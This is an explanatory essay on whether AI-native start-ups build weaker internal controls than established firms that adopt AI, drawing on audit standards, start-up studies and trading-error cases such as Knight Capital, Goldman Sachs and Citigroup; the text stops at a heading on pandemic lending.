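# Do AI-native firms build weaker internal controls than established firms that adopt AI?

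## Internal controls, AI-native firms and how weakness is measured

An internal control is a procedure inside a firm meant to prevent or catch errors, fraud and rule-breaking. Examples include requiring a second signature on a large payment and comparing the firm's books with its bank statement each month. Most of these procedures developed around people because people did the work. Clerks entered invoices, managers approved them, and auditors later reviewed what both had done.

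Since about 2023, a number of start-ups have been AI-native, meaning that their founders designed them from the start so that AI systems do work people would otherwise do. The natural comparison is with incumbents, established firms whose human procedures existed before they adopted AI. Incumbents add AI to approvals, limits and reviews they already have, while AI-native firms must decide which of these to build. Whether AI-native firms have weaker controls matters beyond their own customers, because entrants (new firms competing with incumbents, whether or not they use AI) can push incumbents to drop steps that slow them down.

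Little research directly compares AI-native firms with established firms that adopt AI. Most of the evidence comes from earlier cases in which automated newcomers entered share trading, online lending and banking alongside established firms. The record on AI companies themselves is thin. All this evidence needs careful reading because people may mean several different things by "weak" controls and seldom specify which.

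### One payment to a supplier

Suppose a furniture maker buys $40,000 of timber. A buyer writes a purchase order and the buyer's manager approves it. The warehouse records the delivery. When the invoice comes in, an accounts clerk compares it with the order and the delivery record, which accountants call the three-way match. A more senior colleague approves the payment, and someone in finance releases the money. At the end of the month, another employee who had no part in the payment checks the bank statement against the books.

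The match and the approval are preventive controls, which act before a problem occurs. If a fraudster sends an invoice for timber that nobody ordered, the clerk finds no matching order and the invoice goes unpaid. The month-end check is a detective control, which finds a problem afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the same terms in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). A detective control works only if somebody corrects the problem in time, and with a payment that means getting the money back from whoever now holds it. GAO therefore tells managers to consider preventive controls first and, where they cannot put one in place, to strengthen the detective controls and run them sooner. Banks also have a preventive control called customer due diligence, the checks they must make on who a customer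 is and what the account is for.

No single employee of the furniture maker could have started, approved and recorded the timber payment. Accountants call this segregation of duties. It makes theft harder, since a thief needs an accomplice, and it gives a second person the chance to catch honest mistakes. It can still fail if two employees collude or a chief executive orders staff to skip a step. GAO accepts that some offices have too few staff to split the work and tells them to design another control. In a very small company, that might mean the owner reads every line of the bank statement.

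A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a person can see, question and stop an action before it takes effect. The senior colleague's approval is a human checkpoint. The month-end check is not, because the money has already gone by the time a person does it. A software rule that blocks every invoice without a matching order is a preventive control but not a human checkpoint, because no person takes part. A firm can therefore remove a human checkpoint and still have a working preventive control. GAO rates automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they leave less room for human error. But a software rule cannot catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice that matches its order but comes from the buyer's brother-in-law. An approver might notice this, given time to look. Someone who clears several hundred payments an hour does not have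 that time, so their approval does not work as a human checkpoint.

Larger firms also divide the control work into three lines of defence. The accounts team and its managers, who do the matching and approving, are the first line. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set payment limits, vet new suppliers and challenge the accounts team's habits. Internal audit, the third line, might test a sample of last year's payments. Internal auditors report to the board, which protects them from pressure by the managers whose work they examine (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, dropped the words "of defence" in a 2020 revision (Journal of Accountancy, *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update*), but the old name is still in everyday use.

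The IIA revised the model again in July 2026. Its *Statements of Position* page says that not every organisation has to have an internal audit function. The Chartered IIA, the British institute, adds in *Explained* that a firm may blend the first two lines, which it considers a practical help to smaller businesses. A twelve-person start-up with no internal auditor or compliance officer may therefore be breaking no rule.

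The most detailed guidance on using AI to match transactions comes from COSO, a committee of five US accounting and auditing associations whose framework most US listed companies use to judge their controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises firms to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, with more human review where an error would do more harm. In one of its examples, an AI agent posts a matched transaction to the books only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the transaction breaks no policy. Everything else goes into a queue for a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff must then log the change and sample the results. People therefore no longer review each ordinary transaction, but they control the threshold that helps determine which transactions are posted automatically.

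Using AI changes which duties a firm has to separate. COSO recommends that the people who can configure the AI should not be the people who approve its output, because anyone who holds both powers could loosen the threshold and approve the result. A big company can separate these roles easily enough, but doing so is a real expense for a firm where one engineer does both jobs. COSO also distinguishes a manager who approves an entry after looking only at the AI's match from one who redoes the match on all the items or a sample. Both leave a signature in the file, but only the second has evidence that does not come from the AI.

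### What counts as AI-native

*The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (2026) recommends replacing approval meetings with a few quality checks that AI agents can carry out. It argues that firms put gates before each stage of a project to protect expensive human effort, but once AI agents can draft and test code in minutes, it is cheaper to go ahead and correct mistakes later. This is a fair argument for software, where an engineer can usually undo a bad change, but it applies poorly to the timber payment. *FinRobot* (2025), a paper on AI agents for corporate finance, extends the idea to the accounts department. It contrasts firms that attach AI to isolated tasks with AI-native enterprises, where autonomous software services replace departments and people move up to strategic oversight. Both texts describe how firms ought to work, so they are evidence of intentions,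 not of what any firm's controls look like.

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) classified start-ups from Y Combinator, a large US start-up investor, and other venture-backed US companies by whether they were built around AI, and linked them to workforce data. AI-native firms were 25% smaller than other start-ups of the same industry and year. Managers' share of the staff was roughly 15% lower, and the hierarchy was half a seniority level flatter. Together, the first two figures imply that a typical AI-native firm has about a third fewer managers than a comparable start-up. The unadjusted size gap was wider, at about 13 workers against 42 on average in the Y Combinator sample, according to *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, an article in the human-resources magazine HCAMag. In the broader sample of venture-backed firms, the adjusted size gap was smaller, at 12%.

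Firms with fewer managers have fewer people who could approve a payment, but their controls are not necessarily worse. Kim and Koning did not measure controls. Their findings are correlations, and their comparison group is other start-ups, not established firms. Firms with AI in the product they sell had smaller staffs, but employees' use of AI tools, as far as it can be inferred from job advertisements, did not predict headcount once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A company can sell an AI tutor and still pay its suppliers exactly as a furniture maker does.

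Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, defines an AI-native venture more narrowly, as one that develops AI as its core purpose from its founding and buys ordinary software for everything else. This definition would exclude an accounting firm that its founder staffs almost wholly with bought-in AI agents, but include a model developer with a conventional finance department. A question about controls needs the opposite classification, because it concerns who or what does the work inside the firm. The definition above is based on that.

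Some companies fit neither description. An old company may set up a new AI team that works like a start-up. The team usually inherits the parent's payment limits, compliance staff and internal auditors, but it may be allowed to bypass them to move faster. Other old firms rebuild themselves around AI. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and HCAMag quotes its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, crediting "intelligence tools". After a cut that large, a firm's manual may still contain procedures that were carried out by people who have left.

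Castellacci suggests classifying each use of AI rather than the whole firm. His example of an established firm is KPMG, the accounting and consulting group, which applied an AI assistant bought from the software company SAP to its archive of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half. This use adds AI to existing work, whatever KPMG does elsewhere. The process, such as supplier payments or account opening, is also the useful unit for comparing controls, because an established firm can have one AI-native process among many older ones and a start-up can have a traditional payroll.

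### Three meanings of "weaker"

A firm's controls can be weak because, for example, it has no rule that a second person must approve a payment, or because the rule is so badly written that following it would not stop fraud. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, calls this a deficiency in design in its standard *AS 2201*. Auditors look for one by reading the procedures and asking what would happen if everybody followed them.

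A firm may also have good rules that do not work in practice, for example because the approver signs without looking or shares a password with the clerk. The PCAOB calls this a deficiency in operation, which includes cases where the person performing the control lacks the authority or competence to do it properly. This will matter for AI, because a review by someone who cannot tell good output from bad is a deficient control even if it is always carried out. Finding such failures requires testing actual transactions.

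Last, "weaker" may refer to outcomes, such as more fraud, losses, fines or errors in the accounts. The public cares about these outcomes, but they are an unreliable guide to a firm's controls. A firm with no controls may avoid losses by luck, and even excellent controls don't stop every theft. The PCAOB therefore doesn't allow auditors to conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. They have to test the control directly.

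The distinction matters for the comparison because the two kinds of firm probably fail in different ways. A young firm is more likely to lack a rule, while an established firm has many rules that its staff may no longer follow. A study that only counts written policies will therefore make established firms' controls look stronger than they are. One that counts scandals will tend to overstate weakness in whichever group the authorities are watching.

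Reported control weaknesses are only a partial guide to fraud. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* summarises a study of US listed companies by Matthew Ege, Dain Donelson and John McInnis. Companies whose auditors had reported serious control weaknesses went on to disclose fraud 80 to 90% more often than the average company, but only 36 of the 127 fraud cases followed such a report. Some of the firms in the other 91 cases presumably had weaknesses that the auditors missed. In others, the controls may have been sound but senior managers may have overridden them, which no approval procedure for clerks can prevent.

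### The record from before AI

The largest body of evidence on which companies have weak controls comes from US listed companies after 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act following the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Executives had to certify their companies' controls from August 2002, and the larger companies also needed an auditor's report on them from late 2004. The central term under the law is "material weakness", which means a flaw in financial controls serious enough that a significant misstatement might not be caught in time.

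Material weaknesses were common in the mid-2000s. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, reported in *Materially Weak* (2007) that 1,315 companies had one in 2005, or 9.3% of those listed in the United States, and 1,208 had one in 2006, or 8.6%.

Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, examined 779 companies that disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex, faster-growing or undergoing restructuring. Those with organisation-wide weaknesses were smaller, younger and financially weaker, while those with weaknesses in particular accounts were more often in good financial health but had complex, fast-changing operations.

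Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and Kinney (2007), in *The discovery and reporting of internal control deficiencies prior to SOX-mandated audits*, looked at disclosures from before the auditor's report became compulsory. They too found that firms disclosing weaknesses had complex operations, recent organisational change and fewer resources to spend on controls. Ge and McVay (2005) helps to explain the finding on resources, because the causes that companies gave for their weaknesses included too few qualified accounting staff and a lack of segregation of duties.

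Several of these traits describe AI-native firms, which are young, often growing fast, and designed to run on few staff. Evidence from before AI suggests that they would have more material weaknesses than a large bank or manufacturer even if they used no AI. A raw gap between AI-native firms and incumbents is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on controls. A better approach would compare AI-native firms with other start-ups of the same age and industry, as Kim and Koning did for staffing, and separately compare start-ups in general with incumbents. Complexity and recent upheaval are also associated with weak controls, and a large company fitting AI into forty-year-old procedures has both.

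Material weaknesses can miss failures to prevent errors or losses, because they concern whether a firm's accounts are right. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives the example of a company that protects its stock with security devices, a preventive control, and counts it regularly, a detective control. If the devices failed and thieves took goods, but the next count revealed the loss and the company recorded it correctly, its accounts would be accurate and it might have no material weakness. Similarly, a firm could remove every human check before payment, find its errors promptly afterwards, and report no material weakness. Investors need little more than accurate accounts, but a customer whose money went to the wrong account does.

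The number of reported weaknesses also depends on how closely anyone looks for them. In the Glass Lewis figures, the share of foreign companies with a material weakness rose from 2.4% in 2005 to 7.3% in 2006. This was probably because the reporting rules on controls first reached many of them in 2006, rather than because their bookkeeping became so much worse in a year. Auditors' scrutiny matters too. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their work on controls more heavily. Those opinions were justified, which means the weaknesses had previously gone unreported.

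Congress has since reduced outside scrutiny of new companies' internal controls. In 2010 it permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's report on controls. The 2012 Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act then created a category called the emerging growth company, for newly listed companies with annual revenue below a limit, originally $1 billion and $1.235 billion after an adjustment in 2022. These companies can go without the auditor's report for up to five years. They lose the exemption sooner if their revenue passes the limit, the market value of their publicly held shares grows large enough, or they borrow heavily on the bond market. Their managers must still assess the controls themselves, starting with the second annual report.

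Supporters of the exemption argued that an auditor's report on controls is expensive for a company with a small finance team, and hoped that removing the requirement would lead more young companies to list. As a result, the companies that earlier studies found most likely to have weaknesses are now often the ones where no outsider tests for them. A weakness that managers have not found, or have not admitted, does not appear in the figures. Counts for newly listed companies after 2012 are therefore hard to compare with those for older companies, because a low count could mean that controls are good or that no auditor tested them. Most AI-native firms are not listed and publish no such information, though a few AI developers describe their controls in stock-market filings.

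### Why counts of fines mislead

With so little direct testing, commentators tend to rely on fines, which can go wrong. In an invented example, a country has 20 new banks with 40 million customers between them and 300 old banks with 200 million. Over five years, the regulator fines three of the new banks and seven of the old ones for poor customer due diligence.

| Invented figures | New banks | Old banks |
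|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 20 | 300 |
| Banks with a fine | 3 | 7 |
| Share of banks with a fine | 15% | 2.3% |
| Customers | 40 million | 200 million |
| Fines per million customers | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| The same, if new banks are twice as likely to be caught | 0.0375 | 0.035 |

The new banks look more than six times worse than the old ones by share of banks, but only about twice as bad per million customers. The average new bank in this country has two million customers and the average old one fewer than 700,000, and a bigger bank has more accounts in which something can go wrong. If the regulator also examined new banks more often, making a breach there twice as likely to come to light, halving their rate to allow for this would nearly close the gap, leaving 0.0375 per million customers against 0.035 for the old banks.

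Fines per customer come closer to measuring the risk to a customer. The share of banks fined comes closer to measuring how many firms built bad controls, but it also depends on the banks' size. The adjustment for detection could just as easily go the other way. If the regulator has known the old banks for decades and barely understands the new ones, it may catch the new banks' breaches only half as often. The corrected rate for the new banks would then be 0.15 per million customers, more than four times that of the old banks. The same ten fines can support either conclusion because they don't show how many breaches went undetected.

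The numbers are also so small that one fewer fine among the new banks would take their share from 15% to 10%. Fines often come years after the conduct, so a fine may reflect controls that the bank has since replaced. Comparisons are cleaner when one examiner applies the same test to the same control at both kinds of firm, but such evidence is scarce.

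## High-frequency traders, brokers and banks, 2005 to 2024

Share trading was automated earlier than most industries, and the evidence from it comes closer to a like-for-like comparison than counts of fines do. In 2011 and 2012, researchers at one institution asked high-speed trading firms and their brokers about the same kinds of control. At about the same time, a new US rule set the same minimum controls for every broker with direct access to an exchange. Regulators have since published detailed findings on errors at a large trading company and several of the world's biggest banks.

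### From the trading floor to direct orders

Until the early 2000s, most US orders for shares and for futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date) travelled by telephone and paper. A customer rang a broker, a clerk wrote the order down, a trader on the exchange floor carried it out, and other staff confirmed and settled it. According to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), someone who knew the current price checked the order for clerical errors at each step. Several people therefore had a chance to catch a mistake such as an order to sell a $40 share at $4.

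These looks were human checks that nobody needed to set up as controls, because people had to handle the order anyway. A firm that automates the handling also loses the checks, even if nobody decided to remove them, and then has to build a replacement deliberately.

Some errors got through on the trading floor, and the first stage of automation made certain mistakes easier. Brokers installed screens that let one person type an order and send it to the exchange. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) gives two examples from long-established Wall Street firms. In 2002 a Bear Stearns trader entered a sell order for $4 billion instead of $4 million, and more than $600 million of stock changed hands before anyone caught it. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader used a tool with a built-in multiplier of 1,000 and turned a $10.8 million order into a $10.8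 billion one. The bank had traded $875 million by the time it cancelled the order.

High-frequency trading then replaced typed orders with a program that picks what to buy or sell, sends the orders within tiny fractions of a second and often cancels them just as fast. The term has no legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *High-Frequency Trading*. TABB Group, a market research firm, estimated that trading by algorithm grew from 30% of US share volume in 2005 to about 70% in 2009, and that about 400 of the country's 20,000 trading firms, or 2%, did this trading. Many of these firms were based in Chicago and employed former floor traders, so this new kind of company was often built by people with long experience of the market. A large number had no customers and traded only their own money.

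The first order to reach the exchange at a given price usually trades first. Trading firms paid to put their servers next to the exchange's computers, because every 100 miles added about a thousandth of a second. Checking an order also added time. That had hardly mattered on the trading floor, where a check meant glancing at a slip of paper, but now the delay could make a firm lose its place in the queue.

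High-frequency orders came too fast for people to check, so software took over the checks at up to three points: the trading firm's own system, its broker's and the exchange's. These preventive controls compare each order with preset limits, such as a maximum size or a maximum distance from the current price, and reject any order that breaks one. People were left mostly with detective controls, such as watching the firm's positions on a screen as reports of completed trades came in.

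Detective controls are much less useful when errors arrive so quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, gave an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

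A trading firm that does not belong to an exchange needs access through a broker that does. The broker lends the firm its identity code and remains legally responsible for every order sent under it. Under sponsored access, the firm's orders go straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's computers. If no checks are applied before the orders reach the exchange, traders call it naked access. A broker that offered naked access might not know what the firm was doing and had no way to stop it.

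### What trading firms and brokers told the Chicago Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago held more than 30 interviews with trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses (which settle trades between buyers and sellers) and technology vendors. It spoke to nine proprietary trading firms, which trade their own money, in three cities. Clark and Ranjan (2012) reported on five brokers in *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* Four let customers send orders directly to exchanges, and the fifth took part to voice its concerns about the practice.

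Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and they told the Chicago Fed that they did this to save time. Unlike a start-up that has never thought of a control, these firms knew about the checks, had the software to run them, and chose to leave some out.

A few firms also said that they launched new strategies by altering old code and putting it live within minutes. Elsewhere, moving from development to live trading took months or as long as a year. A few minutes leaves little time for a second person to read the change, let alone test it. This matters more than it would have on the trading floor, because approving a software change is one of the few human checkpoints left. COSO's advice on AI likewise says that several people should approve any change to a matching threshold. Haste had already led to two out-of-control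 programs at one trading firm. The firm added new checks after the first, and a bug introduced while fixing the original fault caused the second.

Runaway algorithms, programs that keep sending orders their owners never intended, were more common than the researchers had expected. Every exchange in the study had experienced at least one, as had two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and two of the four brokers with direct-access customers.

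The sample is far too small to show that the new trading firms had weaker controls, although six of the nine (67%) had experienced a runaway algorithm, compared with two of the four brokers (50%). If chance alone had decided which eight of the 13 firms were affected, six or more of them would have been trading firms 51% of the time (in 657 of 1,287 possible combinations). This is a p-value of about 0.5 on a one-sided exact test. Even if none of the four brokers had been affected, the p-value would have been 0.049, only just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

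The two counts also measure different things. The six trading firms include some that suffered from another firm's runaway algorithm, while the brokers' incidents began in their customers' systems. A broker with many customers has many chances to see such an event, and a trading firm, its broker and an exchange could all report the same one. The researchers also grouped firms by what they did rather than by age, and a broker is not always older than the trading firm it serves.

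Clark and Ranjan describe a trading firm that was selling itself to a competitor in October 2008. As a test, the buyer asked the firm to turn off its risk checks near the close of the market. The checks had been blocking orders caused by an unnoticed fault in the trading system, and once they were off, the system bought $17–18 million of securities in about 40 seconds. The firm could not fund the trades, so its broker had to take over the positions. The checks had worked until then, but they had also hidden the fault, because nobody had asked why they kept rejecting orders.

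In 2009, an exchange failed to acknowledge orders for almost two minutes, during which one customer's program sent it 999,000 orders. Exchange staff noticed, telephoned the firm and deleted the orders at the firm's request. The exchange later limited the number of messages it would accept.

Only one of the five brokers had a formal training process for risk management, and most had no formal procedure for auditing customers with direct access. One had chosen a cheap risk system that took five or six minutes to calculate what its customers owned and owed. All five limited the size of a single order, but only the broker that refused to offer direct access limited how many orders a customer could send each second.

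That broker also kept a person in a fast process. If a customer's account broke its limit, the software prepared an order to sell off the customer's positions, then held it briefly so that staff could review it and stop it. The firm put the human check at this step because it was rare and drastic and a short delay was acceptable, and it left ordinary orders to the software.

### Competition over the speed of checks

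By 2012, brokers were competing on how fast they could check orders. The Chicago Fed found that some advertised their speed, while others ran no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's. A broker could speed up its checks without weakening them by buying better hardware, but dropping a check was the cheapest way to save time, and the customers who cared most about speed were the most likely to leave. One broker told Clark and Ranjan that it had lost customers to rivals that offered naked access or what it called light access, with fewer checks.

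This is one broker's explanation of why its customers left, and the broker had an interest in giving it. An earlier loss at the futures broker MF Global shows more clearly what the pressure could lead to. In February 2008, a rogue trader there made trades outside normal hours that cost the firm $141.5 million. According to the Chicago Fed, the loss happened partly because MF Global had removed trade limits to make trading faster. MF Global was a large, established broker, and it had weakened its own controls to serve customers who wanted speed.

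The brokers also blamed the exchanges, and some said that exchanges had promoted naked access after converting from member-owned clubs into profit-seeking companies. An exchange was well placed to solve the problem in its own market, because checking every order that arrives delays everyone equally and nobody gains by skipping the check. But the exchanges' checks varied, and some were too loose to stop an erroneous order.

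The SEC applied the same reasoning to the whole US market with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Between those dates came the flash crash of 6 May, in which share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November 2011. A broker must run automated checks that reject orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, look erroneous in price or size, or are duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must control the checks, which ended naked access. The broker must also review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

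The SEC argued that the rule might even help competition by putting brokers on equal terms. But it estimated that a broker building a system from scratch would spend about $270,000 on staff, hardware and software, against about $39,500 for one that only had to upgrade. Industry commenters thought these figures far too low, and one put the cost of suitable systems above $2 million a year. The SEC replied that most brokers already came close to complying. That suggests competition had led only a minority of brokers to drop their checks.

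One commenter objected that the added delay would make some smaller trading firms' programs useless and put those firms out of business. The SEC accepted that the rule might drive some small firms out but judged it worthwhile anyway. If the commenter was right, these entrants' business depended partly on not having the control, and they could not have added it and survived.

After the SEC announced the rule, one broker gained customers who had previously had naked access elsewhere, while two others noticed no effect, according to Clark and Ranjan. Customers who could no longer choose a broker for its light checks began to look for other advantages, such as connections to more exchanges around the world. This is what one would expect from a common minimum, since brokers then have to compete on something else.

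But the rule let each broker set its own limits, requiring only that they be "reasonably designed". Some brokers immediately warned that unless regulators listed the checks they wanted, trading firms would move to whichever broker had the fewest. Compliance was also patchy. In 2014 Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million for giving market access to thousands of traders whom it could barely identify, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

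### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Thirteen months after the rule took effect, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. Knight traded for itself and handled share orders for other brokers, including the online brokers that served small investors. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the causes went back nine years.

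Knight's order router was a program that split customer orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone started the function after that, it would no longer stop when the order was complete.

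In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure at Knight required one to. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

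Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake on 1 August, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of its staff at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The 97 e-mails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused marker started Power Peg, which kept sending new orders long after each customer order had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

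As soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up on the firm's main risk-monitoring screen. The screen sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. It was also not connected to the systems that sent the orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block anything, and the position grew to more than 3,000 times that size.

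Knight's staff could therefore see the problem but had no quick way to stop it, and no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

Knight had some controls. Other groups in the company had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had an automatic shutdown for some strategies if losses passed a limit. Other systems checked orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. In the PCAOB's terms, the lack of this comparison was a deficiency in design.

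In 2011, Knight's compliance department had followed its procedure for reviewing controls and concluded that the firm complied with Rule 15c3-5. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

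Knight could be classed as either a new firm or an established one. Founded in 1995, it was young compared with the Wall Street banks, and in its early years it took business from traders who worked by telephone. It also relied on software far more than a traditional floor firm did. But by 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares, and it had a compliance department, a listed parent company and a router full of old code. A function it had abandoned nine years earlier brought it down, which could not have happened to a firm without some history. The missing double-check does look like a young firm's omission, but Knight was 17 years old by then.

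Knight is therefore better counted as an established firm in 2012, and its collapse is better evidence about automated processes than about new companies. It nearly went bankrupt and merged with the trading firm GETCO within a year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under the market access rule.

### Errors at Goldman Sachs and Citigroup

Goldman Sachs, founded in 1869, had its own accident on 20 August 2013, while trading options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. An internal system held tentative offers from Goldman's traders and paired them with customers' orders. The offers were supposed to reach an exchange only if the system found a match. After Goldman installed new software, a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that the firm sent about 16,000 of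 them to the exchanges in less than an hour, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

Goldman's price checks should have stopped most of these orders, but the firm had set them far more loosely for the hours before the market opened than for the trading day. Goldman also had circuit breakers, which Knight's router lacked, to cut off outgoing messages when they came too fast. The breakers worked, but an employee then lifted several by hand. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a legal commentary on the case, adds that control staff did this repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it. Goldman had a policy on when staff could lift a breaker but had not circulated it properly, and the employees responsible did not fully understand it.

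Goldman's automated control caught the error, but the staff who served as a human check used their authority to restart the orders, which let the error through. A person who can override a preventive control is a safeguard only if they have the time and information to find out why it triggered.

According to The Star, Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades as clearly erroneous. An option sold for $1 regardless of its value is easy to recognise as a mistake. Most of Knight's trades took place closer to market prices, and the exchanges let nearly all of them stand. Comparing the losses would therefore make Goldman's controls look about twelve times better than Knight's, when much of the difference came from the exchanges' decisions.

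The SEC found another gap at Goldman, unrelated to the accident, that closely resembled Knight's. Only once every 30 minutes did the firm calculate how much of its capital limit it had used, and it had no automatic way to stop orders if it went over. For several months it had also left some business units out of the calculation. Goldman paid $7 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Another SEC case against Goldman concerned a manual review that staff mostly did not carry out. Short sellers sell shares they have borrowed, and before a sale their broker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the shares are available to borrow. Goldman's software approved short sellers' requests automatically until its list of available shares ran out, then passed the rest to a team for further review. At its peak, the queue grew to more than 20,000 requests a day. The team could not examine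 them one by one, and it processed about 98% of them with a function in the order system instead of looking for another source of shares. The written procedure included a manual review where one was needed, so in the PCAOB's terms this was a deficiency in operation.

Citigroup's accident came on 2 May 2022, a decade after Knight's. A trader on its London desk wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of this and passed the remaining $189 billion to a program that would sell it in pieces over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, and some share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes.

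In May 2024 two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's London trading arm a total of £61.6 million. They found that it had no hard block to reject the whole basket. The trader received a pop-up warning with 711 messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the warning without scrolling down. Staff who monitored trading in real time were too slow to pass on alerts.

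The warning made the trader the last human check on the order, but it also made that check almost impossible to carry out. Like the approver who clears several hundred payments an hour, a person facing 711 messages will tend to click past them. A one-line message giving the total value of the basket might have stopped the sale, since a trader who meant to sell $58 million would not knowingly approve $444 billion.

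These banks had large compliance departments, internal auditors and decades of written policy, which the trading firms of 2005 mostly lacked. They still had missing or badly set limits of the kind that sank Knight. The banks could absorb the losses, but a small trading firm often can't. The Chicago Fed reports that in 2003 a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds after an employee who had nothing to do with its algorithms switched one on, and that the firm took 47 minutes to realise it. Because one missing limit can bankrupt such a firm, its owners have a strong reason to install good ones.

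The published cases can't show which group made more errors. Regulators publish their findings about banks and large brokers, but a private firm that trades only its own money can hide a mistake that doesn't put it out of business. The Chicago Fed warned in 2010 that many errors by high-speed firms might be hidden from public view. The record therefore probably understates errors at the newer firms, though nobody knows by how much.

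### Whether the market access rule reduced errors

The best evidence on the rule's effects concerns trading costs. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* examined the period after November 2011, when the last part of the rule took effect and brokers had to check customers' orders against credit and capital limits. The checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. Firms that stand ready to buy and sell then had more time to update their prices when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders. They passed all of this gain on to other investors through lower trading costs.

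The small firms that told the SEC they could not survive the delay were therefore at least partly right. The study also weakens the usual defence of light checks, that investors benefit from the speed. Some of the speed in this case had come at investors' expense, and they were better off when everybody slowed down a little. The study does not show whether the rule prevented mistakes, because it measured prices and trading costs and did not count erroneous orders.

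We can't use penalties to judge whether the rule reduced errors. No broker could break the rule before it existed, so the number of fines under it rose from zero regardless of whether errors became more or less common. The Knight and Goldman accidents don't show that the rule failed either, because nobody can see the accidents that other brokers' new checks prevented. A proper test would compare the number of trades that exchanges cancelled as clearly erroneous, per million orders, before and after 2011 for each type of firm. These trades were common enough to count, as one broker told Clark and Ranjan that they happened about 20 times a month on average.

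In June 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, asked staff for proposals to improve how firms manage the risks of trading algorithms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two years later the agency fined Merrill Lynch, by then part of Bank of America, $12.5 million under the market access rule. Merrill had the required checks but had set many of them so loosely that its erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the limit on a single order was 5 million shares.

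## Online lenders and banks in the US pandemic loan programme, 2020 to 2022

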